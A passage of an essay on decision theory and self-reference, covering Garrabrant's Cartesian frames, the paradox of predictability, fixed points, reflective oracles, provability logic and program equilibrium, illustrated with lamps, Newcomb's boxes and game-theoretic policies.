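We can see what he means by trying to add a row to the lamp's table. Suppose the agent could also smash the lamp. A smashed lamp is not on, so the rule requires the world that choosing "on" leads to, where the lamp is on and in one piece. Smashing it therefore fails too. Extra skill, knowledge or equipment wouldn't help the agent, because any choice they added would lead to a world where the lamp is on or to one where it isn't, and would fail in the same way.

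The columns show which kind of failure we have. If every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S, we can write the missing row by copying a₀ in the columns inside S and a₁ in the others. If any column is mixed, there is at least one conditional policy that no row could implement.

This impossibility depends on the agent's power over the lamp. Suppose somebody has cut the cable, so the lamp stays off whatever the agent chooses. Under the rule, the agent should then choose "on". But since "on" and "off" now lead to the same world, both choices implement the rule. So an agent can follow the instruction to press the switch if and only if the lamp is off, provided that pressing it doesn't affect the lamp. Nobody can follow the original instruction to *have the lamp on* if and only if it is off, whether or not the cable is cut.

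### Where do the choices come from?

Garrabrant's introduction describes an agent with "the freedom to choose between multiple possibilities". A commenter asked where this freedom is, if freedom means not being completely constrained by prior causes. Garrabrant and colleagues stipulate that the agent may pick any row of the table, so the question has no answer within the theory. For a program that always takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem, we can draw a table with two rows or a table with only the row the program follows. The definitions apply to both tables and don't determine which one is right.

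The results depend heavily on the choice of table. An agent with only one row observes every fact, because the only conditional policy we can form is "if S, do the one thing you do; otherwise, do the one thing you do". It also controls nothing, as long as there is at least one environment. An incompatibilist who gives every deterministic agent a single row would have to say that a thermostat in a sealed room observes, in Garrabrant's terms, the weather outside.

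At the other extreme, we can treat the walker and the weather as one agent, with four choices and a single environment. This agent controls every fact that holds in some of the four worlds but not all. It can observe only trivial facts, such as the fact that it either rains or doesn't. Garrabrant accepts that it seems odd to say that an all-powerful agent can observe only trivial facts while a powerless one can observe everything. He answers that in this framework, the closest thing to perceiving a fact is being able to make one's choices depend on it.

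An agent can therefore lose the ability to observe something when it gains the ability to affect it. Suppose the walker with a forecast acquires a machine that can produce rain on a sunny day. The "sun" column is now mixed, so whether it rains no longer counts as observable, even though she can see out of the window as well as before.

In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the walker is born. This adds a third column to the table, with the same entry in every row.

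| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Never take it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Take it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Take it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

The walker no longer controls whether she carries an umbrella, because she can't ensure that she will exist to carry one. She can ensure only that she carries one if there is no meteor. But she does "observe" whether the meteor strikes, even though she is never born in the worlds where it does. Her choices make no difference in the meteor column, so she trivially follows any instruction for it. Garrabrant calls this an odd feature. It means that "observable" can apply to a situation the agent will never be in.

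### Describing the same worlds in more detail

Whether a fact is observable also depends on how much detail the possible worlds contain. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, illustrates this with an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. In the following simplified version, the AI can either guess or check the number, and checking heats its processor.

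| | The number is prime | The number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Say "prime" without checking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without checking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Check, then answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Check, then answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |

We first ignore temperature. The policy "if the number is prime, act as in the first row; otherwise, act as in the second" gives the right answer in both columns, and so does the third row. We can find such a row for every other pair too, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

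If the worlds include the temperature, the same policy requires the AI to be right and cool in both columns. No row does this, so whether the number is prime is no longer observable, even though nothing about the AI or the number has changed. A better-cooled machine might have the missing row, so the row isn't contradictory.

Describing the lamp differently doesn't rescue the lamp rule. Garrabrant shows that if two descriptions can both express a fact, the agent controls it under one if and only if it controls it under the other. Only whether the agent can observe the fact may differ between them. So an agent that controls the lamp under one description controls it under every description that includes whether the lamp is on, and by the theorem it can't observe that fact under any of them. A description that leaves out the lamp avoids the contradiction only because we can no longer state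 the rule.

### When the condition leaves out the time

People can follow the rule "switch the lamp off if it is on now, and on if it is off now" because its condition and its instruction concern different times. We can represent this by specifying, for each world, whether the lamp is on at eight o'clock and whether it is on at nine.

| | On at eight | Off at eight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | on, then on | off, then off |
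| Reverse it | on, then off | off, then on |
| Make sure it is on | on, then on | off, then on |
| Make sure it is off | on, then off | off, then off |

The agent observes whether the lamp is on at eight and controls whether it is on at nine. The rule "have the lamp on at nine if and only if it is off at eight" is the second row. If we delete the times, the rule becomes "have the lamp on if and only if it is off", which nobody can follow. The contradiction appears because we have used the same name for the lamp's state at eight and its state at nine.

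An electric bell works by a rule of this kind. When current flows, an electromagnet pulls the hammer away from a contact and breaks the circuit. The current stops, the hammer springs back, and the current flows again. If we describe the circuit without mentioning time, we get the contradiction that current flows if and only if it doesn't flow. Including the short delay before the hammer moves removes the contradiction. Similarly, a person can keep switching a lamp off whenever it is on and on whenever it is off, because each flick of the switch responds to the lamp's state a moment earlier.

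A Cartesian frame has no built-in notion of time, and its worlds can represent a single moment or a whole history. But Garrabrant thinks the theorem suggests a direction of time, since the facts an agent can observe must in some sense come before the facts it controls.

The definition of "observable" isn't enough to recover that order when an agent acts more than once. *Time in Cartesian Frames* describes Yosef, who chooses the first and third digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s. When he chooses the third, he can set it to 0, set it to 1, copy the second digit or write its opposite. He can't make the first digit depend on the second, so the second digit isn't observable in his frame as a whole. It becomes observable if we treat the first digit as part of the environment and consider only his choice of the third. He can therefore follow the rule "write the opposite of the second digit" when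 he writes the third digit, but not when he writes the first.

### Observing the contents of a transparent box

Garrabrant later concluded that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) offers another definition of observation, in a part that he describes as much more speculative than the rest. A *factored set* describes each possible world by its values on several independent factors, much as latitude and longitude describe a place on a map. Two questions about the world are *orthogonal* if no factor helps determine the answers to both. They are orthogonal *given* some fact if, once we know that fact, learning the answer to one doesn't change the probability of any answer to the other, whatever probabilities we give to the factors.

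Let A be the agent's choice, E a fact, and W everything the agent cares about. A observes E if:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E is true.
2. Given that E is false, A is orthogonal to W.

Together, these conditions let the agent safely choose as if E were true, because its choice doesn't affect whether E is true, and if E is false, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about.

For example, let A be the walker's decision about what to do if it rains, and let E be the fact that it rains. Both conditions hold, because her decision doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference on sunny days, when she acts on a separate decision. If A is instead the lamp switch and E is the fact that the lamp is on, the first condition fails because the switch controls the lamp.

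The first condition also fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Let A be the decision about what to do upon seeing a full box B. The predictor decides whether to fill B by forecasting A, so A helps determine whether B is full. The agent therefore does not observe the box's contents in Garrabrant's sense, even though it can see them. Parfit's hitchhiker likewise does not observe that he is in town, because his decision about what to do there affects whether he arrives.

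Counterfactual mugging violates the second condition instead. The agent's decision about whether to pay after heads has no effect on the fair coin, but if the coin lands tails, that decision determines whether the predictor hands over $10,000. An agent that sees heads and refuses to pay treats its decision as irrelevant to the worlds where the coin landed tails. Garrabrant suggests that agents might make such assumptions to simplify their decisions, even when the assumptions are only approximately true.

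An agent can still respond to what it sees in box B. With a perfect predictor, the Cartesian frame has one environment and four rows, one for each policy. Two of the policies lead to a full box and two to an empty one, so the agent controls whether B is full. By the theorem, it can't also observe this in the frame's technical sense. In particular, no row implements "if B is full, act as someone who always takes both boxes; if B is empty, act as someone who always takes only B".

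Yet "take both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty" is one of the four policies in the table. It sounds like the rule the theorem excludes, but implementing that rule means ending up in the same *world* as the agent being copied. Someone who always takes both boxes finds B empty, so no agent can copy this result while B is full. The ordinary policy only requires the agent to take both boxes if it sees a full B, which never happens to an agent with this policy. The theorem therefore doesn't remove any of the four policies from the agent's options.

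Factored sets may also help to separate an agent's expectation about the lamp from the lamp's actual state. Garrabrant notes that the effects of a decision can seem to come before it, because the agent uses a model of those effects to decide. He proposes that the model comes before the decision and the effects come after it. An agent can therefore follow the rule "Have the lamp off tonight if you now expect it to be on, and on if you now expect it to be off", as long as its expectation turns out to be wrong.

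## Can an agent defy a prediction it has been shown?

A simple machine can defy a forecast on a screen, just as an agent can defy its own expectation about a lamp. At eight o'clock, a predictor types her forecast for the lamp, "on" or "off", and it appears on the screen. A sensor reads the forecast, and at nine the machine switches the lamp to the opposite state. No predictor can therefore display a correct forecast on the screen, however much she knows about the lamp.

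### What logic excludes and what it leaves to physics

Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* lists three conditions that cannot all hold if the predictor never makes a mistake: the predictor makes a forecast about the device, the device receives it, and the device works properly. Any two can hold together. The table shows what might happen when one of them fails.

| Condition that fails | What might happen |
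|---|---|
| She makes a forecast | The screen stays blank, and the lamp does whatever its builder chose for a blank screen |
| The lamp receives it | She writes "on" on a hidden card, somebody else types "off", and the lamp comes on |
| The lamp works properly | The screen shows "on", a wire comes loose, and the lamp comes on |

We can deduce by logic alone that at least one condition fails, but not which one. Which one fails depends on the wiring, the people in the room and what happened beforehand. The lamp is consistent with both logic and the laws of nature, since we can build one.

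No agent can follow the lamp rule, "have the lamp on tonight if and only if it is off tonight", whatever the world is like. The machine's rule, "have the lamp on at nine if and only if the screen shows 'off' at eight", leads to the same contradiction only if we assume that the screen always shows a correct forecast, and the obvious response is to drop that assumption.

We could keep it only by accepting some strange coincidences. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, compares the puzzle to Lewis's time traveller, who always fails to kill his grandfather for some ordinary reason. If a perfect predictor kept typing forecasts into machines like our lamp, something would have to go wrong every time, and the beginning of the universe would have to be arranged to make this happen. We don't expect wires to come loose whenever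 somebody types a forecast, so it is much more reasonable to expect the forecast to be wrong.

### Scriven's avoider

The *paradox of predictability* is the puzzle of how a device like this could defeat a predictor who knows everything relevant about a deterministic world. Much of the debate began with Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. In his main argument, the predictor keeps her forecast secret, and the person she is predicting works it out for himself. I will call this person the avoider. Scriven assumes that:

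- the avoider chooses rationally between at least two acts, each of which he would perform if he decided to
- surprising the predictor is worth more to him than any difference between the acts
- he knows all the information that the predictor uses, and has time to work out what it implies before he chooses

Suppose this information were all true and implied that the avoider will turn left. The predictor would conclude that he will, and he would work this out and turn right. The information would then have implied something false, which true information can't do. Scriven concludes that the information either contains a mistake or doesn't imply any prediction. He therefore denies that a predictor could succeed in these conditions, even one who tells nobody what she expects.

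An avoider could also choose at random. If there are *n* acts, the predictor then has a 1 in *n* chance of guessing correctly. If he instead works out her prediction and does something else, that chance falls to zero. With two acts, this raises his chance of surprising her from one half to certainty.

Scriven argues that he could do the opposite of an announced prediction even if the predictor knew everything about him. He supports this with an experiment on himself. Somebody guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a 50% chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced, so the chance that none has matched is 25% after two rounds and below 0.1% after ten. Since Scriven can defy every guess, it would be odd to suppose that he is powerless only when the guess comes from somebody who knows everything.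 He admits that turning right in response to "you will turn left" is a fairly trivial feat.

Scriven notes that an avoider with *n* possible acts can falsify the forecasts of at most *n* − 1 predictors who all disagree. For example, if we connect two screens to the lamp and one shows "on" while the other shows "off", one of them will be right.

### The race to finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that the argument has a hidden premise. The predictor's failure is interesting only if she had enough time and computing power to finish her calculation. The avoider also needs enough to finish his, or he won't discover her forecast. But each has to work out the results of the other's calculation, she to predict what he will do and he to discover her forecast.

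Scriven assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. For any given avoider, there could be a predictor powerful enough to finish, and for any given predictor, there could be such an avoider. It doesn't follow that there could be a pair in which both finish, just as it doesn't follow from "for every number there is a larger one" that two numbers could each be larger than the other. If only the predictor finishes, her forecast is right, and if she doesn't finish, she has to guess.

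If Scriven gives the avoider unlimited time, we can give the predictor unlimited time too, and then both would calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true. Lewis and Richardson therefore accept that there could be powerful predictors and powerful avoiders, and deny only that Scriven's two characters could exist together.

This is a good reply to the version with a secret forecast, but it doesn't apply to the lamp, which only has to read one word from a screen. As Ismael points out, the predictor can use as much time and computing power as she likes, because the lamp responds after she has finished. Changing her mind doesn't help either, since the lamp responds to whichever forecast ends up on the screen.

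### Predictors inside and outside the world

Suppose the lamp's world is deterministic. The past and the laws of nature then settle both what the screen shows (P) and what the lamp does (A). The prediction is correct only if P equals A. Determinism doesn't guarantee this, and the lamp is wired so that P and A always differ.

An observer outside this world can make a correct forecast, P\*, because nothing inside the world responds to it. If she knows that the predictor types "off" after failing to find a correct answer, she can work out that the screen will show "off" and the lamp will come on, so she correctly sets P\* to "on". Dorst credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with explaining, in a 2010 paper, that the paradox arises only when the prediction is a physical event in the same world as the device.

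A predictor inside the world can still be right, though. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that the predictor may know that the lamp will come on. She can store this forecast in her memory, where it is physical and correct, but she can't reveal it without making it false. On this account, the lamp and the well-informed predictor are both possible, but she can't display a correct forecast.

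This also shows where Scriven went too far. His avoider can work out even a secret forecast, so the predictor can't form one without changing what happens. But if the world is deterministic, a complete description of its past and laws implies what the avoider will do, and an outside observer could infer it from that description.

Ismael argues instead that nothing inside a deterministic universe could be a "natural oracle", a system that can predict the whole future from its knowledge of the past. In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete, because something missing from it might also exert a force. Nobody inside the universe can check that the list is complete. In special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so the events that determine what happens here tomorrow include some whose influence can't have reached us today.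 Determinism therefore doesn't imply that anybody inside the universe could know enough to predict the future.

Ismael may be right about natural oracles, but this doesn't explain what goes wrong with the lamp. To predict the lamp, we only need to know what the screen will show and that the lamp works, not the state of the universe. She gives a similar example, in which you write a short program that does the opposite of any forecast you give it, then try to predict its output. You know everything you need to know about the program, but your forecast is one of the causes of its output.

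Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying natural oracles. They compare it to somebody's claim that you will eat eggs tomorrow morning and that hearing this prediction will make you decide against eggs. The claim is incoherent, so it doesn't describe anything that could happen, but this doesn't show that nobody can predict breakfasts or that nobody can refuse eggs. The same verdict seems right for the lamp.

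Dorst accepts that the combination is logically impossible but wants to know why. He compares this to looking for an illuminating proof of a theorem we already know to be true. His explanation uses Lewis's view that the laws of nature are patterns in everything that happens, including the future. He argues that the predictor can't yet know the laws if a working device of this kind lies in her future. Rummens's observation makes this explanation seem unnecessary, because a predictor could know the laws and know that the lamp will come on, but have no way to display that forecast without changing the result.

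Ismael's *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024) distinguishes three reasons why we might fail to find something out. If a wall blocks our view, we are ignorant of what is behind it. If we open a fridge to check whether its light is on, we disturb what we wanted to observe. The lamp is an example of the third, which she calls *interference*, where the fact we want to state depends on our stating it. She argues that interference explains the sense in which the future is open to us. Zhu, one of her commentators, objects that she moves from the instability of what we can represent to the instability of the facts without justifying the step. The lamp gives this objection some support, since somebody in the next room who keeps quiet can know exactly what it will do.

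### Forecasts that stay correct

We can now say more precisely which agents a predictor can announce her forecasts to. Let R(f) be what an agent does when it sees the forecast f. The forecast is correct if and only if

R(f) = f

A *fixed point* of a rule is a value that the rule returns unchanged. With two possible forecasts and two acts, an agent has four policies.

| If the screen shows "on" | If the screen shows "off" | Correct forecasts |
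|---|---|---|
| lamp on | lamp on | "on" |
| lamp off | lamp off | "off" |
| lamp on | lamp off | both |
| lamp off | lamp on | none |

An agent can follow any of these policies, including the last. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of the 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael asks whether you could adopt a policy of acting against every prediction you hear, and whether you would then be able to carry it out. Ismael suggests that most people would say yes to both. The last row of the table supports this answer, because it specifies an act for each thing the screen could show.

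Some questions to a computer work the same way. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines asking a computer whether the answer it is about to display will be "no". The computer can't answer truthfully, because displaying either answer makes the other one correct. Another computer could correctly answer the same question about the first. If we replace "no" with "yes" in the question, either answer is true when the computer displays it, as with the obedient agent in the third row.

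The situation changes if the lamp has a dimmer. Suppose the screen forecasts a brightness from 0 to 100, and the lamp shines at 100 minus that number. A forecast of 30 produces a brightness of 70, but a forecast of 50 produces a brightness of 50, so it is correct.

Such a number always exists if the response is *continuous*, meaning roughly that it has no sudden jumps. Let the forecast x be any number from 0 to 1, and let R(x) also lie between 0 and 1. Then the difference R(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 1. If the difference changes without jumping, it must equal zero for some x, and that forecast is correct. When a forecast consists of several numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

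In 1954, economists used this mathematics to answer a common worry about the social sciences, that people will react to any published prediction and so make it false. Herbert Simon applied the mathematics to election forecasts, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, treated the problem more generally.

Suppose 55% of voters would support a candidate if there were no polls, but some like to help the underdog. For every percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, she loses a quarter of a point. If a pollster publishes 55%, she gets 53.75%, and the forecast is wrong. The pollster should instead solve

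x = 55 − 0.25(x − 50)

which gives x = 54. A forecast of 54% costs her one point and is therefore correct. The same method works for prices. If farmers who hear a high price forecast plant more and push the price down, there is some forecast at which they plant exactly enough to make it true.

Scriven objects that people's responses can change abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, some of a candidate's supporters might switch sides as soon as a forecast shows him winning. Suppose he gets 52% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or less, and 48% if it is higher. Then no forecast is correct, because the result is above every forecast up to 50% and below every forecast over 50%. If he would still win with 51% after the switch, a forecast of 51% is correct.

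Scriven also points out that Simon's pollster has to know how people would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one, which the voters themselves don't know. A rich voter who repeated the poll could work out the forecast and make it fail, but he would have to react to the final number itself. If he only shifts the vote smoothly in response to the forecast, the pollster can include his effect in the equation.

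### Announcing a probability

Scriven says that an avoider can falsify a forecast that gives only a probability just as easily. If the predictor says that he will choose from the first half of his list *r*% of the time, he can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. This fails when *r* is 50, for the same reason that the dimmer fails at half brightness.

To defeat every announced probability, the avoider's chance of switching the lamp on must jump at some point as the announced probability changes. For example, he could always switch the lamp on when the announced probability of "on" is 50% or less, and always switch it off when the probability is higher. Every announced number is then wrong. But a real device might not be able to do this perfectly. Suppose a needle on a dial shows the probability, and the sensor makes small random errors in reading it. When the needle is near 50%, the lamp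 will sometimes come on and sometimes stay off. The chance of its coming on then changes smoothly as the needle moves, so at some position the needle shows the correct probability. A sensor that reads a word or a digit from a screen needn't have this problem.

A more general version of the problem in computer science is whether one program could predict all others. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Dorst explains that if such a predictor existed, we could write a new program that used it to predict whether the new program itself would stop, and then did the opposite. As with the lamp, the new program would be easy to write, so we conclude that the general predictor is impossible.

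*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this result by promising less. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with a probability greater than *t*?" The program may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle too. The oracle must follow these rules for any program that is certain to produce an output of 0 or 1:

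- if the probability is greater than *t*, it answers "yes"
- if the probability is less than *t*, it answers "no"
- if the probability is exactly *t*, it may answer at random

Let output 1 mean "lamp on". Our defiant program queries the oracle on whether the program will switch the lamp on with probability greater than ½. If the answer is "yes", the program leaves the lamp off, and if the answer is "no", it switches the lamp on. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers "yes".

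1. If *q* = 1, the lamp is certain to stay off. The probability of "on" is then 0, so the oracle should have answered "no".
2. If *q* = 0, the lamp is certain to come on. The probability of "on" is then 1, so the oracle should have answered "yes".
3. So the oracle must answer at random, which it may do only if the probability of "on" is exactly ½.
4. The lamp comes on whenever the answer is "no", so the probability of "on" is 1 − *q*. Therefore *q* = ½.

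The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, and the program does the opposite of that answer. If the program used a threshold of 0.9 instead, the oracle would answer "yes" 10% of the time, and the lamp would come on the other 90%. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can follow these rules for every such program at once, although no ordinary computer could implement it.

The oracle's answer is about the probability that the lamp will come on, as it stands before the oracle tosses its coin. The program acts after it has received the answer, so the oracle isn't a perfect predictor, and anyone who took "yes" to mean "the lamp will come on" would be wrong every time. The oracle is consistent because its answer isn't about what the lamp will do once the program has received it. It also matters that the program can't predict the coin, since otherwise it could respond to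 the result before the oracle gave it.

### Acting when there is no proof that one will act

Some rules have a consistent solution even though they seem to defy a prediction and involve no randomness. Consider an agent with the rule "I act if and only if it is not provable that I act". Here "provable" means provable from some fixed set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and the agent's program. If A stands for "I act" and □A for "it is provable that I act", the rule is

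A ↔ ¬□A

Suppose the axioms are consistent, and suppose there were a proof that the agent acts. Since checking a proof is mechanical, the axioms would also prove that this proof exists. They would then prove that the agent doesn't act, because its rule is not to act when there is such a proof. That would make the axioms inconsistent, so there is no proof that the agent acts. The agent therefore acts, as its rule requires.

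Our argument that the agent acts assumed that the axioms are consistent, which, by Gödel's theorem, they can't prove themselves. They can prove "if these axioms are consistent, the agent acts", but, as we said earlier, they can't prove that the agent acts, even though it does.

By contrast, "I act if and only if I do not act" is A ↔ ¬A, which is false whether the agent acts or not. The consistent rule looks almost the same, but every mention of the act on its right-hand side comes after "it is provable that". This avoids the contradiction because whether the agent acts and whether the axioms prove it are separate facts, which can differ.

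The *fixed-point theorem* of provability logic, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in the 1970s, generalizes this. If A appears on the right-hand side only inside "it is provable that", the rule has a solution that doesn't mention A, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. In our example, the solution is "the axioms are consistent".

We can see why by working out the answer in stages, using a standard model of provability. A statement counts as provable at a stage if it is true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every statement counts as provable there.

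| Rule | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if and only if it is not provable that I act | doesn't act | acts | acts | acts |
| Act if and only if it is provable that I act | acts | acts | acts | acts |
| Act if and only if it is provable that I don't act | acts | doesn't act | doesn't act | doesn't act |

In the first row, it counts as provable at stage 0 that the agent acts, so the agent doesn't act. At every later stage, "I act" isn't provable because it was false at stage 0, so the agent acts. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, the answer the row settles on is what the agent really does. We can always fill in the next cell because it depends only on the cells to its left. With "I act if and only if I do not act", each cell would depend on itself, so we couldn't fill in even stage 0.

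The second row is an example of Löb's theorem, which implies that an agent will act if its rule is to act whenever it can prove that it will. Without "provable", the corresponding rule is "I act if and only if I act", which is true whether the agent acts or not. So putting "provable" before the act gives exactly one answer, whether the rule without it had none or two. The third row has the same form as playing chicken with the universe.

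The stages play the same part as the hours in the machine's rule. The lamp's state at nine depends on what the screen showed at eight, so it doesn't depend on itself. If we require the screen to show the lamp's state at nine, the rule is contradictory again. Similarly, if we required the axioms to prove every truth about what the agent does, "it is provable that I act" would be equivalent to "I act", and the agent's rule would have no solution.

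### Defying the predictor in front of the boxes

An agent facing Newcomb's two transparent boxes may try to prove the predictor wrong by following the policy "take both boxes if B is full, and take only B if B is empty". Whether this can succeed depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts.

In the usual version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do with a full B. Our agent would take both boxes, so she leaves B empty. The agent then takes only B and gets nothing. This doesn't defy her forecast, which was that the agent would take both boxes if B were full, not that it would take both boxes now. Her forecast is about one entry in the agent's policy, and that entry is the same whatever she puts in the box. A response that doesn't depend on the forecast always has a fixed point.

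Suppose an agent in this version sees that B is *full* and resolves to take both boxes. The predictor forecast what the agent would finally do, including whether it would make and keep such a resolution. If she is perfect, the agent won't keep it. It may simply change its mind, and nothing has to physically stop it from taking both boxes. If it does take both, this shows that she was not perfect.

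In another version, the predictor promises to fill B if and only if the agent will in fact take only B. The contents of B now show the agent a prediction of its own act, as the screen did in the lamp example.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Contents that match the agent's act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | take B only | full | $1,000,000 |
| take B only | take both | full or empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
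| take both | take B only | neither | none consistent with the promise |
| take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |

As before, the predictor can't keep this promise to the defiant agent in the third row, which wins $1,001,000 if she fills B and nothing if she doesn't. She could toss a fair coin to decide whether to fill B, as a reflective oracle would. The agent would then take only B half the time and win $500,500 on average. Before the toss, it would be correct to say "there is a 50% chance that this agent will take only B". But B's contents would no longer be a correct forecast, because the agent would look inside and do the opposite every time.

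To follow this policy, the agent only needs to see whether B is full and be able to pick up one box or two. But it can't follow the policy in front of a predictor who always keeps this promise. Because the boxes are transparent, the agent can learn the predictor's forecast by looking. If B were opaque, an agent that wanted to defy the predictor would first have to work out her forecast, and Lewis and Richardson's question about who finishes calculating would matter again.

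## Can two policies be possible separately and impossible together?

A predictor who fills box B if and only if the agent takes only B follows the rule "do what the other does". An agent that defies her follows the rule "do the opposite of what the other does". Either could follow its rule with a different partner, but they can't both follow their rules with each other. Game theorists face the same conflict when they let players make their acts conditional on each other's, and they usually avoid it by limiting the policies that players may use.

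### Copying and opposing

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Ann's policy is to do what Bob does, and Bob's is to do the opposite of what Ann does.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | only Ann keeps to her policy | only Bob keeps to his policy |
| Ann defects | only Bob keeps to his policy | only Ann keeps to her policy |

Ann's policy requires the two acts to be the same and Bob's requires them to differ, so no outcome satisfies both. But each policy has a consistent outcome when paired with many other policies.

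| Ann's policy | Bob's policy | Outcomes that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| copy | always cooperate | both cooperate |
| copy | always defect | both defect |
| copy | copy | both cooperate, or both defect |
| always cooperate | oppose | Ann cooperates, Bob defects |
| oppose | oppose | either one cooperates and the other defects |
| copy | oppose | none |

Unlike the lamp rule, neither policy contradicts itself. We get the lamp rule only when we combine them, because Ann's act would then have to be the opposite of itself.

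*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a commercial example. Two shops advertise the same product at $500, and each promises to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both adverts, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

One response is to allow such policies and accept that some combinations have no outcome. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, call an outcome *coherent* if every player does what her policy prescribes, given what everybody does. They show that a pair of policies can have no coherent outcome, exactly one, or several. For example, if Ann's policy is to cooperate if and only if both players cooperate, and Bob's is to defect if and only if both defect, every outcome is coherent except the one where Ann cooperates and Bob defects. Van der Hoek and colleagues don't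 see this as an objection, since other solution concepts in game theory can also give no answer or several. But it is a problem for a player comparing policies by their payoffs, because a pair with no coherent outcome has no payoff, and a pair with several may have more than one.

The clash also disappears if the players take turns. If Bob acts first and Ann sees what he does, she can copy him, but he can't make his action depend on hers. If they act at the same time, we have to specify what a conditional policy may depend on.

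### Policies in levels

Nigel Howard's theory of *metagames* (1971) arranges conditional policies in levels. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, players at the lowest level choose acts. At each higher level, a player chooses a rule for responding to the opponent's rules at the level below.

Suppose Bob is at level one, so he has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy and oppose. Ann is at level two, so each of her rules assigns an act to each of Bob's four rules, and she has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Applying Ann's rule to Bob's rule gives her act, and applying Bob's rule to her act gives his, so every pair of rules has exactly one outcome.

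None of Ann's 16 rules ensures that she matches Bob. If Bob's rule is to do the opposite of what Ann does, her rule makes her either cooperate or defect, and he does the other. The levels avoid the contradiction because Bob responds to Ann's act, while Ann responds only to his rule.

This is enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose Bob copies Ann's move, and Ann cooperates if Bob's rule is "copy" and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate. If Ann defected, Bob would defect too, and if Bob chose another rule, Ann would defect. Neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*.

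The number of rules grows quickly with each level. A player responding to Ann's 16 rules would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules to choose from. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why Howard's model had few applications.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) lets each player submit a computer program that can read the other program's source code. One such program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot faces defection, and so gets at most the payoff of mutual defection. The pair is therefore a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs.

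CliqueBot's condition can't lead to a contradiction because it concerns the text of the other program, which exists before either program runs. A program could instead run its opponent to see what the opponent does. Suppose Ann's program runs Bob's and copies the result, while Bob's runs Ann's and does the opposite. Ann's program starts Bob's, which starts a new copy of Ann's, which starts another copy of Bob's, and so on forever. Both programs run exactly as written, but neither ever chooses an act.

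So for programs, we have to ask whether they halt, which is a different question from whether their policies are consistent. Two programs that each run the other and copy its result never halt either, although two outcomes would satisfy both policies.

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. In any other language, he would require each program to output an act no matter which programs it faces. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement for a set of programs. A set is *mutually halting* if each program in it halts and outputs an act against every program in the set, including itself.

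Comparing programs' texts is safe but crude. If someone adds a space to CliqueBot's text, the new version and the original defect against each other even though they work the same way. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider comparing the programs' behavior instead, but no general method can determine whether two programs always behave alike.

### Devices that always give an answer

Kalai and colleagues keep the idea behind Tennenholtz's solution without the programming. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, such as a lawyer, a contract or an advert. The device selects her act, and it may respond to the opponent's device but not to the act that the opponent's device selects. Formally, if D₁ and D₂ are the sets of devices and S is the set of pairs of acts, the model includes a function

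R: D₁ × D₂ → S

that assigns a pair of acts to every pair of devices.

The shops can then avoid their contradiction by referring to each other's *posted* price. If both post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. We could also include devices labelled "copy" and "oppose", but R would have to assign them a definite pair of acts when they meet, so one label would be wrong for that pair.

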